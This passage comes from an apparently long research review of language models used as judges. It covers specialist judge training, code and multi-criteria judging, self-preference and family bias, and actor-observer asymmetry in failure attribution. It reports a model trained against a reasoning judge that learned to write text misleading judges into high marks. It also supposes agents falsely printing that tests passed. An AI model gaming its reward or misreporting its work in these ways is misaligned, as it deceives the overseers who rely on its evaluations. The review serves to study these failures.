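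Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 2 and 9. A judge that scores them 3 and 8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, while one that scores them 8 and 4 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The reward depends mostly on picking the better answer and not at all on whether the judge's reasoning is sound.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, used far fewer examples. They started with 10,000 labelled pairs and kept those that a model misjudged at least once in three tries. After removing near-duplicates and doubtful labels, they had 707 pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a justification for each verdict, and the judge learned to imitate them. Huang and colleagues kept only R1's closing explanation, not its long working, because they expected one key difference would usually be enough to decide between two answers. Judges that learned from the full working did worse in the end. They then trained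 the judge on several thousand more labelled pairs, mainly by reinforcement learning on its verdicts.

### Margins over general models

On a test with human labels, JudgeLRM-7B roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, which is about a hundred times larger. JudgeLRM-7B had a higher F1, 75.1% against 72.5%, but R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, 78.7% of the time against 78.3%. Leaving out ties, which were about a tenth of the test, reduced JudgeLRM-7B's lead in F1 to 0.1 points.

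Comparing JudgeLRM-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, shows the effect of the training more clearly. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 59.8% on the same test, which supervised fine-tuning raised to 68.0% and reinforcement learning to 75.1%. Without ties, reinforcement learning raised F1 by 9 points, from 74.5% to 83.5%, so some of the 15-point gain probably came from handling ties better. Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was larger in categories where more of the judgments needed reasoning, but with only five categories, this pattern is only suggestive.

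Think-J's largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a public test of judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.2%, GPT-4o 86.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2%, but all three are 2024 models, and much better ones now exist. Qwen2.5-32B, the model Think-J started from, had already scored 86.5%, so training added only 4 points. Specialist training doesn't guarantee a good judge. JudgeLM-33B, an older specialist trained on 100,000 examples, scored 66.6%.

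The 7-billion-parameter version of Think-J gained more, rising from 77.4% to 85.3%. It improved by 21.7 points on difficult chat requests but only 3.1 on reasoning, which covers maths and code. Training on preference labels may help a judge learn what people want from an answer more than it helps the judge find mistakes in calculations.

### Specialist judges of code

A small general model can beat larger specialists at judging code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. Each pair had one right and one wrong answer, and the models had to pick the right one without running any code. Qwen3-8B, a general model that reasons at length before answering, was right 65.6% of the time. Three specialist judges with 14 to 70 billion parameters were right 56–57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

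This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to judge. The two largest specialists started from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that doesn't reason at length. The comparisons of JudgeLRM and Think-J with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o have the same problem, because the models differ in both size and starting model. Comparing JudgeLRM and Think-J with their own Qwen2.5 base models removes both differences, but it only shows that practice at judging is better than no further practice. It doesn't show whether practice at the task would have helped more, which a buyer choosing between a performer and a judge-only evaluator would want to know.

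*CodeJudgeBench* allows that comparison for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and three versions of it with further training. The table shows how often each picked the right answer. In the last type of pair, the judge saw a problem and two examples, each an input with an output, and had to pick the one with the correct output.

| Model | Further training | New programs | Repaired programs | Outputs | Average |
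|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.2% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging | 65.5% | 67.8% | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Coding | 65.9% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Maths, then coding | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

Training to judge slightly lowered the average score, while training to solve problems raised it by 1.3 points in one case and 9.2 in the other. RM-R1-32B, a larger judge from the same series, fell further below its base model, scoring 62.6% compared with 67.7%.

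The models differed most when judging outputs. With no program to read, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so it makes sense that practice at solving helps. On new programs, the judge-trained model did slightly better than its base model.

RM-R1 is also a weak test of what training to judge code could achieve. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too little code, because data for training judges often focuses on general human preferences. If so, the table partly reflects how relevant each model's training was to code. The general models also had instructions to write their own solution first and compare the answers with it, while the specialists used their developers' prompts.

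A stricter test changed part of the ranking. A judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong program for the same problem, so a single wrong verdict meant failure. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, RM-R1-14B succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for its base and 29.9% for AceReason. On programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AceReason again did better than RM-R1-14B, 61.1% to 52.6%. Jiang and colleagues think AceReason did worse than expected because its verdicts depend on the order in which it sees the two programs.

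### One preference, many criteria

A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why, so a judge trained on such labels may learn only to form an overall impression. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to questions about images. People compared each pair of answers on one criterion at a time, such as logic or concision, and often preferred different answers on different criteria. The judges then made the same comparisons.

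Three of the specialist judges started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so both size and starting model are fixed. These are their results on reasoning problems:

| Judge | Right on every criterion | Right on both of two conflicting criteria | Right about use of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.7% | 25.6% | 46.9% |
| R1-Reward | 19.0% | 24.6% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 16.7% | 16.4% | 53.1% |
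| UnifiedReward | 11.9% | 13.2% | 64.2% |

All three specialists were better than the base model at judging how well an answer used the image, but none was better when two criteria favored different answers. The base model was no better than chance in those cases, since guessing separately on each criterion would get both right a quarter of the time. UnifiedReward did much worse than chance because it usually picked the same answer on every criterion. On open-ended questions, each specialist was right on every criterion about 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the base model.

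Xiong and colleagues found that practice at the task had a similar side effect. Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to solve problems with images had become less sensitive to conflicts between criteria. Rewarding a model for one overall outcome may narrow its judgment, whether it practises solving or judging.

### Training other models against a specialist judge

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still be unsafe to use as a reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as a gold standard, counting its scores as correct by definition, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some models learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning and then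 training with reinforcement learning.

Before training, models generally agreed more with the gold standard when they reasoned. Training nearly closed this gap. It raised Qwen3-14B's agreement without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The trained reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, training hardly changed the gain from reasoning, which stayed at about 5 points. Qwen3-8B was right 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it before training, and 90.0% and 94.8% after. The trained judge that reasoned made about half as many mistakes as the one that didn't. The judges in this comparison also had the same size and starting model.

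Liu and colleagues next used the scoring judges to train three other models, and the two kinds of judge differed much more than their agreement scores suggested. When the judge didn't reason, the trained models' rewards climbed towards the maximum, but their scores from the gold standard eventually collapsed. Using a larger judge only delayed the collapse. When the judge reasoned and had 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced better results than the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, despite having a lower agreement score.

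But the rising scores didn't mean better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained against the smaller reasoning judge, and found that it had learned to consistently write text that misled judges into giving high marks. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a widely used benchmark. On that benchmark, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked.

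Reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning, led to the same collapse as judges that didn't reason. Imitating the gold standard's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, so that whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

### Gathering evidence by acting

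All the judges so far reached their verdicts by reading and reasoning. A judge can also run a program, look up a record in a database or repeat the steps that an agent took. (An agent here is a model that carries out a task by using software.)

Running a piece of work gives a judge a fact about that piece, whereas practising the task changes what the judge can do across many problems. Someone who can't program can run a program and see it crash from a bug that an expert might miss when only reading the code. The right answers in *CodeJudgeBench* came from known test results, so a judge with access to those results could have picked the right program every time without any coding skill.

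Running the work also differs from solving the problem first, because a test result can contradict what the judge believes. But deciding what to test and what result to expect requires knowledge of the task.

### Writing programs that check work

Models that write their own checks tend to reject too much valid work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and software environments for 222 tasks. The tasks involved calling the right software functions, changing the state of a system (for example, by exchanging a customer's order) or fixing code. For each task, the model had to write a program that would pass or fail any proposed solution, rather than do the task itself. On code and system-state tasks, it could try things out in the environment before writing the program.

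The researchers then ran each program on solutions that the model hadn't seen. There were 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones, including 798 deliberate attempts to trick the checker. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1–70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, accepting 67.4% and rejecting 94.6%. On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid function calls, but only 40.2% of valid code fixes and 27.7% of valid changes to a system's state.

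Most rejections of valid solutions came from programs that rejected everything, which accounted for 88–96% of such rejections in records from nine of the models. In separate runs of GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs rejected every solution, so the other two-thirds must have accepted nearly all the valid ones. Programs that reject everything also inflate the rejection rates for invalid work.

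Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements that the task didn't contain. In one banking task, the program rejected all nine valid solutions because they included a harmless lookup that wasn't on its list of permitted actions. In a retail task, the program's list of keywords for identifying office items left out headphones.

Doing the task first can help a model avoid such a failure, because it then has a correct result to test its program against. On one retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange itself to find out what the final state should be, and its program accepted all nine valid solutions. In another run, the same model used different agent software and never completed the exchange, and its program accepted none of the valid solutions. Both programs rejected all eight invalid solutions. Yin and colleagues picked this single case to explain a difference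 in scores, and the two set-ups differed in other ways.

But doing the task once produces only one solution, and a checker must accept every valid solution. Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty checking programs. For eight, the model had tested the program only on solutions that happened to satisfy the program's mistaken requirement. For the other eight, the model had never seen the program accept a correct solution. A single successful attempt would have exposed the fault in those other eight only if the program wrongly rejected it.

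Gathering evidence also uses up resources. On 127 of the tasks, a model could run things in the environment only 20 times while writing its program. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 4 tasks at low reasoning effort and on 77 at high effort. The extra activity barely changed its overall score, and on many tasks the model ran out of runs before it had written a program to test.

### Choosing among agents' attempts

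A judge can also benefit from evidence that another system has gathered. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among agents' attempts at a task. The judge read the full record of each attempt, including the commands the agent had run and their results, but ran nothing itself.

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which attempt to choose. The attempts succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, and the chosen ones succeeded 86.5% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved nearly two-fifths of the possible improvement, even though it is an older model that would almost certainly do worse at these tasks. When it chose among attempts by three models to fix real software bugs, with one attempt per model, it raised the success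 rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Part of the benefit came from a finer way of scoring. An ordinary judge reports only its most likely mark, but Kwok and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to each possible mark:

score = Σ (probability of mark × mark)

Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would mark both 5. Kwok and colleagues instead weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives 4.6 and 4.9. They also averaged the scores over three criteria and eight repetitions.

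They illustrate the method with two attempts to speed up a database query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then checked that the new one gave the same results. The other never made this comparison on the real database, and its attempt failed. In 100 trials, an ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and rated the two equally 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, while the finer scores gave 77.

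The same method let a general model beat specialists at judging videos of robots. Qwen 3.6, with 35 billion parameters and no training for this job, picked the video that showed more progress 87.4% of the time. RoboReward-8B, a specialist trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, scored 81.4%. The two models differ in size and starting model, but Qwen scored only 70.8% when it gave ordinary marks, so its lead came from the scoring method. The method also reduced the average error in RoboReward-8B's own marks from 1.11 to 0.72.

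A judge that relies on an agent's record depends on the agent to produce useful evidence. The agent might never run the test that would reveal its mistake, or it might print a message that its tests had passed when it hadn't run them. A judge that only reads the record could believe that message, while one that runs the tests itself might catch the mistake.

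## Judging one's own work and work that resembles it

Having a model check its own work is convenient because it needs no second model. But a judge that only reads and reasons may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. This is a clear reason to expect a model to be a worse judge of work that it wrote, or that a similar model wrote.

Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers, answers from others in its family, and answers from other families.

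Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, and in that case it was no larger for better solvers. Gain rose slightly with solving ability when models judged others in their family, and was largest when they judged models from other families.

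To check whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues paired 12 of the models as solver and judge in all 144 combinations, including each model with itself. The solver kept answering until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

The comparison is a little unfair to self-judging, though. A strong model's own answers are usually right, which leaves little to improve, while the other families' answers include many from weaker models. This difference can't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers. But *Variation in Verification* found that judges in general have trouble catching strong models' mistakes, so a strong model may be no worse at catching its own mistakes than other judges are.

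### How alike two models are

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions are. They used the three smallest models from each family, which gave 24 pairings of different models within families and 108 across families. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each problem, they compared the two models' lists, u and v, by cosine similarity:

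similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The average over all problems gave one score for each pair of models.

Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's, both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

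Such scores reflect topic and wording as well as reasoning, so Lu and colleagues tried a second measure, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text. Some text, such as Llama 3's short, conventional solutions, is predictable to most models, so they subtracted each solver's average across all judges. False acceptances again rose with similarity. Gain again fell with similarity across families but rose very slightly within them.

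Neither measure separates similarity from ability. Two strong solvers will often both reach the right answer, so their solutions probably look alike, and their few mistakes are hard to catch. This could explain some of the link between similarity and leniency. The family labels are also imprecise, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Some cross-family pairs are therefore related models, which probably makes judges from other families look less useful than they are.

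### Mistakes that survive a first check

Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models tend to check their work while solving, which could also explain the small gains from self-judging. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers and catches 30 of them before it responds. If it runs the same check on the remaining 10, it will catch few of them, because it already missed them once. A different model that also catches three-quarters of mistakes, but misses different ones, would catch seven or eight.

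This would explain the small gains and the high rate of false acceptance, even if the model doesn't favor its own work. It also fits the finding that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely check their work while solving, gained something from judging their own answers. But it doesn't show whether a model is worse at catching its own mistakes than another model's equally subtle ones.

To find out, researchers need several judges to assess the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about medical images. Six small vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's mistakes were to all the judges.

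All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

The models may have made the same mistake twice. When they answered a question again without seeing their first, wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Self-reference is therefore a poor safeguard when the judge is also the author, because its new answer will usually confirm the old one. In the earlier formula for self-reference, this puts *s*, the chance that two wrong answers match, at about 0.8 or more. Some questions have only two possible answers, which makes a repeat more likely.

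Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the judge a narrower question. If a model's first and second answers disagree, for example about which lung is affected, a fresh copy of the model looks only for the feature that would show which is right, without seeing either answer. In an initial test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. A fuller version reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer.

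Without such a check, giving a model its own verdicts as feedback helped little. After five rounds of answering and judging, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted. The models corrected at most 5.9% of these initially wrong answers.

### Choosing among one's own answers

A model can also judge itself by answering a question several times and picking the best answer. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 AIME problems, which are easy to score because their answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times. At least one answer was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

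By Jain's measure, GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the improvement a perfect judge would have made, and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43%. If this means improvement over a random choice, GPT-5.4-mini's judgment had some value, and choosing at random would have given it the right answer on about 35% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer also fell short of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

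Replacing the author as judge with a stronger model from another family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 points, while a weaker outside judge lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, these changes amount to three problems and two, so they could easily be due to chance. Their direction is plausible, since a judge with different blind spots still has to be able to follow the mathematics. But even the stronger judge closed only part of the gap, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in telling right answers from wrong ones, regardless of who wrote them.

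Jain also found that the stronger of the two models had the larger gap between producing a right answer and picking one. Jain concluded that the gap widens with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Justified and harmful self-preference

A judge that usually prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues separated the two possibilities by using questions with known answers. Each judge saw its own answer and another model's in both orders, and picking different answers in the two orders counted as a tie. From the pairs with exactly one right answer, Chen and colleagues calculated two rates:

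- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the times the judge picked its own answer, the share in which that answer was right.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the times the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, the share in which the judge picked its own.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate rate of 96.57%, so the answers of its own that it preferred were almost always correct. But its harmful rate was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a set of factual exam questions. Across all pairs, it preferred its own answer only 55% of the time on MATH500 and 52% on MMLU.

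Both rates can be high because a strong model's own answer is usually the right one. Suppose that in 200 pairs with one right answer, the judge's own answer is right 190 times. It picks its own answer in 185 of those cases and in 9 of the other 10. It is then correct about 95% of the time when it picks its own answer, but it catches only one of its ten mistakes. Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU, although they made fewer mistakes.

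A high harmful rate doesn't prove that authorship matters, though. If a judge got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, and it might have chosen any plausible wrong answer over the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They defined self-preference as the excess:

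excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

It competes against the same right answer in both cases. The table shows results for two large judges, in percentage points. The first figures differ from Chen's because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probability of voting for its own answer rather than counting final verdicts.

| Judge | Problems | Probability of picking its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions tested |
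|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ (code) | 25.8 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MBPP+ (code) | 38.7 | 9.0 | 63 |

Across 16 models and nine datasets, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. That average includes many small models with no excess and some judges that favored other models' wrong answers over their own. For Qwen2.5-72B, the comparison explained only 60–69% of the effect on these three sets. So earlier studies were probably measuring mostly the difficulty of the questions, but some strong judges seem to favor their own mistakes.

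The excess could still come from the judge repeating its mistake. To examine this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own answer. The results were similar, though less precise, which suggests that how the judge had written its answer also mattered.

The studies also had different results on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference on MATH500 and MMLU, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues used the stricter comparison and found inconsistent effects, and step-by-step reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. Reasoning may therefore make a judge better at hard questions without making it fairer to other models' answers.

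### Work without an answer key

Without known answers, researchers can still ask whether a judge rates its own work more highly than other judges rate the same work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the measure of bias was

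bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its author

All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the list of criteria that came with the ranking barely changed the average. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

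These figures can't be used to rank the models by bias, because an answer that the other judges already rank highly has little room to rise. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias, measured at 0.97 places, could hardly have exceeded one.

Marks and ranks can also give different impressions of how a judge treats its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It presumably marked everyone's answers strictly.

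Ansari and colleagues measured disagreement between judges, not error. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the model that wrote an answer could have judged it correctly while the other judges were wrong. It seems unlikely that this was true of all eight models that wrote answers.

A judge may also favor answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this with four older families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family chose between answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers.

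Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by checking, for example, whether Qwen answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. By this measure all four families favored their relatives, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human opinions of the answers, where two people had agreed on them, did not reduce the effect. Checking only whether each judge preferred its own family's answers to other families' was misleading because the answers differed in quality. That test made Qwen, which had the strongest answers, look very biased, with an excess of 16 points, and made Yi, which had the weakest, look unbiased.

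Familiar wording may explain much of this. On average, the judges gave each token of a relative's answer about twice the probability of a token in an unrelated model's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since something else relatives share could affect both.

Family was also a smaller problem than answer order. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's pick in 55.4% of cases.

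If familiar text causes the bias, the bias should disappear when there is no familiar text to recognize. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The models then judged these sets of choices, none of which contained any model's own wording. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

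Several judges gave their own choices higher marks, but other judges often liked those choices too. After Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for one's own choices was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. With those two judges included it was 0.18, but an analysis that let the bias differ between judges found no significant overall preference. So models don't seem to favor choices because they made them, at least when the wording is the same for everyone. But no story element is a mistake, so this experiment can't show whether a judge would repeat its own errors.

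### Telling a model whose work it is

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the judge who made the choices. They paired each judge's own choices with another model's choices that the judge had marked about equally. They described each set to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

On average, the judges scored choices labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, regardless of who had made them. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher marks to work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower marks to work labelled as someone else's. A similar test on research proposals found a smaller effect of about 0.2 points out of 10 on the overall score, but judges gave slightly lower feasibility scores when told the proposals were their own.

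In the medical study, however, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. One possible reason is that a model may not connect a product name with itself, while the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias in this study.

Where an error appears in a conversation can also matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. It reports that 14 open models that don't reason at length tended to correct the errors in the user's message but not those in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Since the researchers inserted the errors in both cases, the models' knowledge and habits of reasoning can't explain the difference.

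### The same failure as actor and as reviewer

A judge often has to decide why something went wrong, as well as whether it did. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of a failure depends on its role. The idea comes from psychology, where the actor-observer asymmetry is a proposed tendency for people to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves.

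GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures with no clear cause. In one, an agent is asked to "clean up" some code and removes the unused parts, which may not be what the request meant. Half the records involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents. Each model read every record twice, once after being told that it had done the work itself and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times, it had to blame either the agent or outside factors, such as vague instructions.

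Each group had 100 records, so the numbers in the table are also percentages. "Kinder as actor" means the model blamed outside factors when the work was supposedly its own, but blamed the agent when reviewing. "Harsher as actor" means the reverse.

| Model | Human user: kinder as actor | Human user: harsher as actor | Two agents: kinder as actor | Two agents: harsher as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
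| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 6% of cases with a human user and 26% of cases with two agents, while the other models changed theirs in 15–33% and 28–39%, respectively. Every model was more lenient as the actor much more often than it was harsher. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the role itself must have had an effect.

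GPT-5.1's low rate with human users is weak evidence that it is fair. It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 cases, so it may just be siding with users.

These records can show that a model is inconsistent, but not which of its verdicts is right. Li and colleagues therefore also used tasks in which the cause of failure is known. One part of a system retrieves evidence, and a second part uses it to answer a question. If necessary evidence is missing, the cause lies outside the second part. If the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong, the error comes from the second part. The questions came from FinQA, which involves calculations from financial reports, and Spider, which requires writing database queries.

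| Model | FinQA: correct about the cause | FinQA: verdict changed with role | Spider: correct about the cause | Spider: verdict changed with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9% | 20.1% | 55.6% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.1% | 52.7% | 34.2% | 32.3% |
| ReTAS (4B) | 71.2% | 12.4% | 61.4% | 21.9% |

When a verdict changes between the two roles, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so role causes errors. But Li and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for both roles, which doesn't show whether the actor or the reviewer was right more often. The answer would also depend on the mix of cases. In the FinQA test set, faulty reasoning was more common than missing evidence, so a judge that tended to blame the agent would have an advantage.

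The prompts also specified an attitude for each role, telling the model to act as a "defensive Executor" or a "critical Observer", so some of the changes may come from following these instructions. Li and colleagues give no figures for how often GPT-5.1 changed its verdicts on these tasks.

The accuracy figures are also low. About 65% of the answers in the Spider test set were correct. If the scores cover the whole set, a judge that never reported an error would have scored about 65%, higher than every model in the table.

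ReTAS, the most consistent model, is a version of Qwen3-4B that Li and colleagues trained to state the first reaction its role suggests, test it against the evidence and then decide on a cause. The untrained model was more lenient as the actor in 22.7% of cases on FinQA and 22.2% on Spider. Training reduced these rates to 5.4% and 10.2%. It also rewarded ReTAS for naming the right cause, so the model's better accuracy may come partly from practice at these tasks. Asking the untrained model to consider both roles left its accuracy almost unchanged on FinQA and raised it by only 2.4 points on Spider.

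## How people who act and people who watch differ as judges

Language models tend to be lenient towards their own mistakes, and some blame outside factors more readily when told that a failure was theirs. People often do the same. People's reasons are easier to study in some ways, because psychologists can randomly assign some people to do a task and others to watch.

Some studies of people compare how a performer and an onlooker judge the performer's own work. Others compare how practitioners and non-practitioners judge a third person's work, which is closer to the choice between an AI that performs the task and one that only judges it. The two kinds of study can give opposite results. Circus performers, for example, are bad judges of their own acts but good judges of each other's.

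### Confidence in an answer

*Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997) reports three experiments on how well people judge whether an answer is right. In one, 14 "actors" tried to name 60 countries from their outlines and each country's relative area, population, literacy rate and hemisphere. They also estimated the chance that each answer was right. Another 14 people, the observers, saw the same clues and an actor's answers, and made the same estimates. A further 14 observers wrote down an alternative answer before they judged.

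The other two experiments had the same three roles. In one, actors guessed the years of 100 historical events, and everyone judged the chance that the true year fell within a given range around the guess. In the other, actors prescribed drugs for simulated patients, and everyone judged the chance that the treatment would work.

Koehler and Harvey measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

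Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| | Countries | Dates | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' success rate | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Actors' confidence | 38% | 43% | 60% |
| Observers' confidence | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| Confidence of observers who also answered | 52% | 48% | 55% |
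| Actors' Brier score | 0.115 | 0.227 | 0.292 |
| Observers' Brier score | 0.208 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Brier score of observers who also answered | 0.210 | 0.274 | 0.276 |

Everyone was overconfident. The actors judged their own answers on countries and dates more accurately than the observers did. On treatments, the actors were more confident than the observers, but the differences in Brier scores were small enough to be due to chance.

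A Brier score combines two abilities, which matter for different reasons:

Brier score = u(1 − u) + calibration error − resolution

The share of right answers is u. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual success rates, and resolution measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

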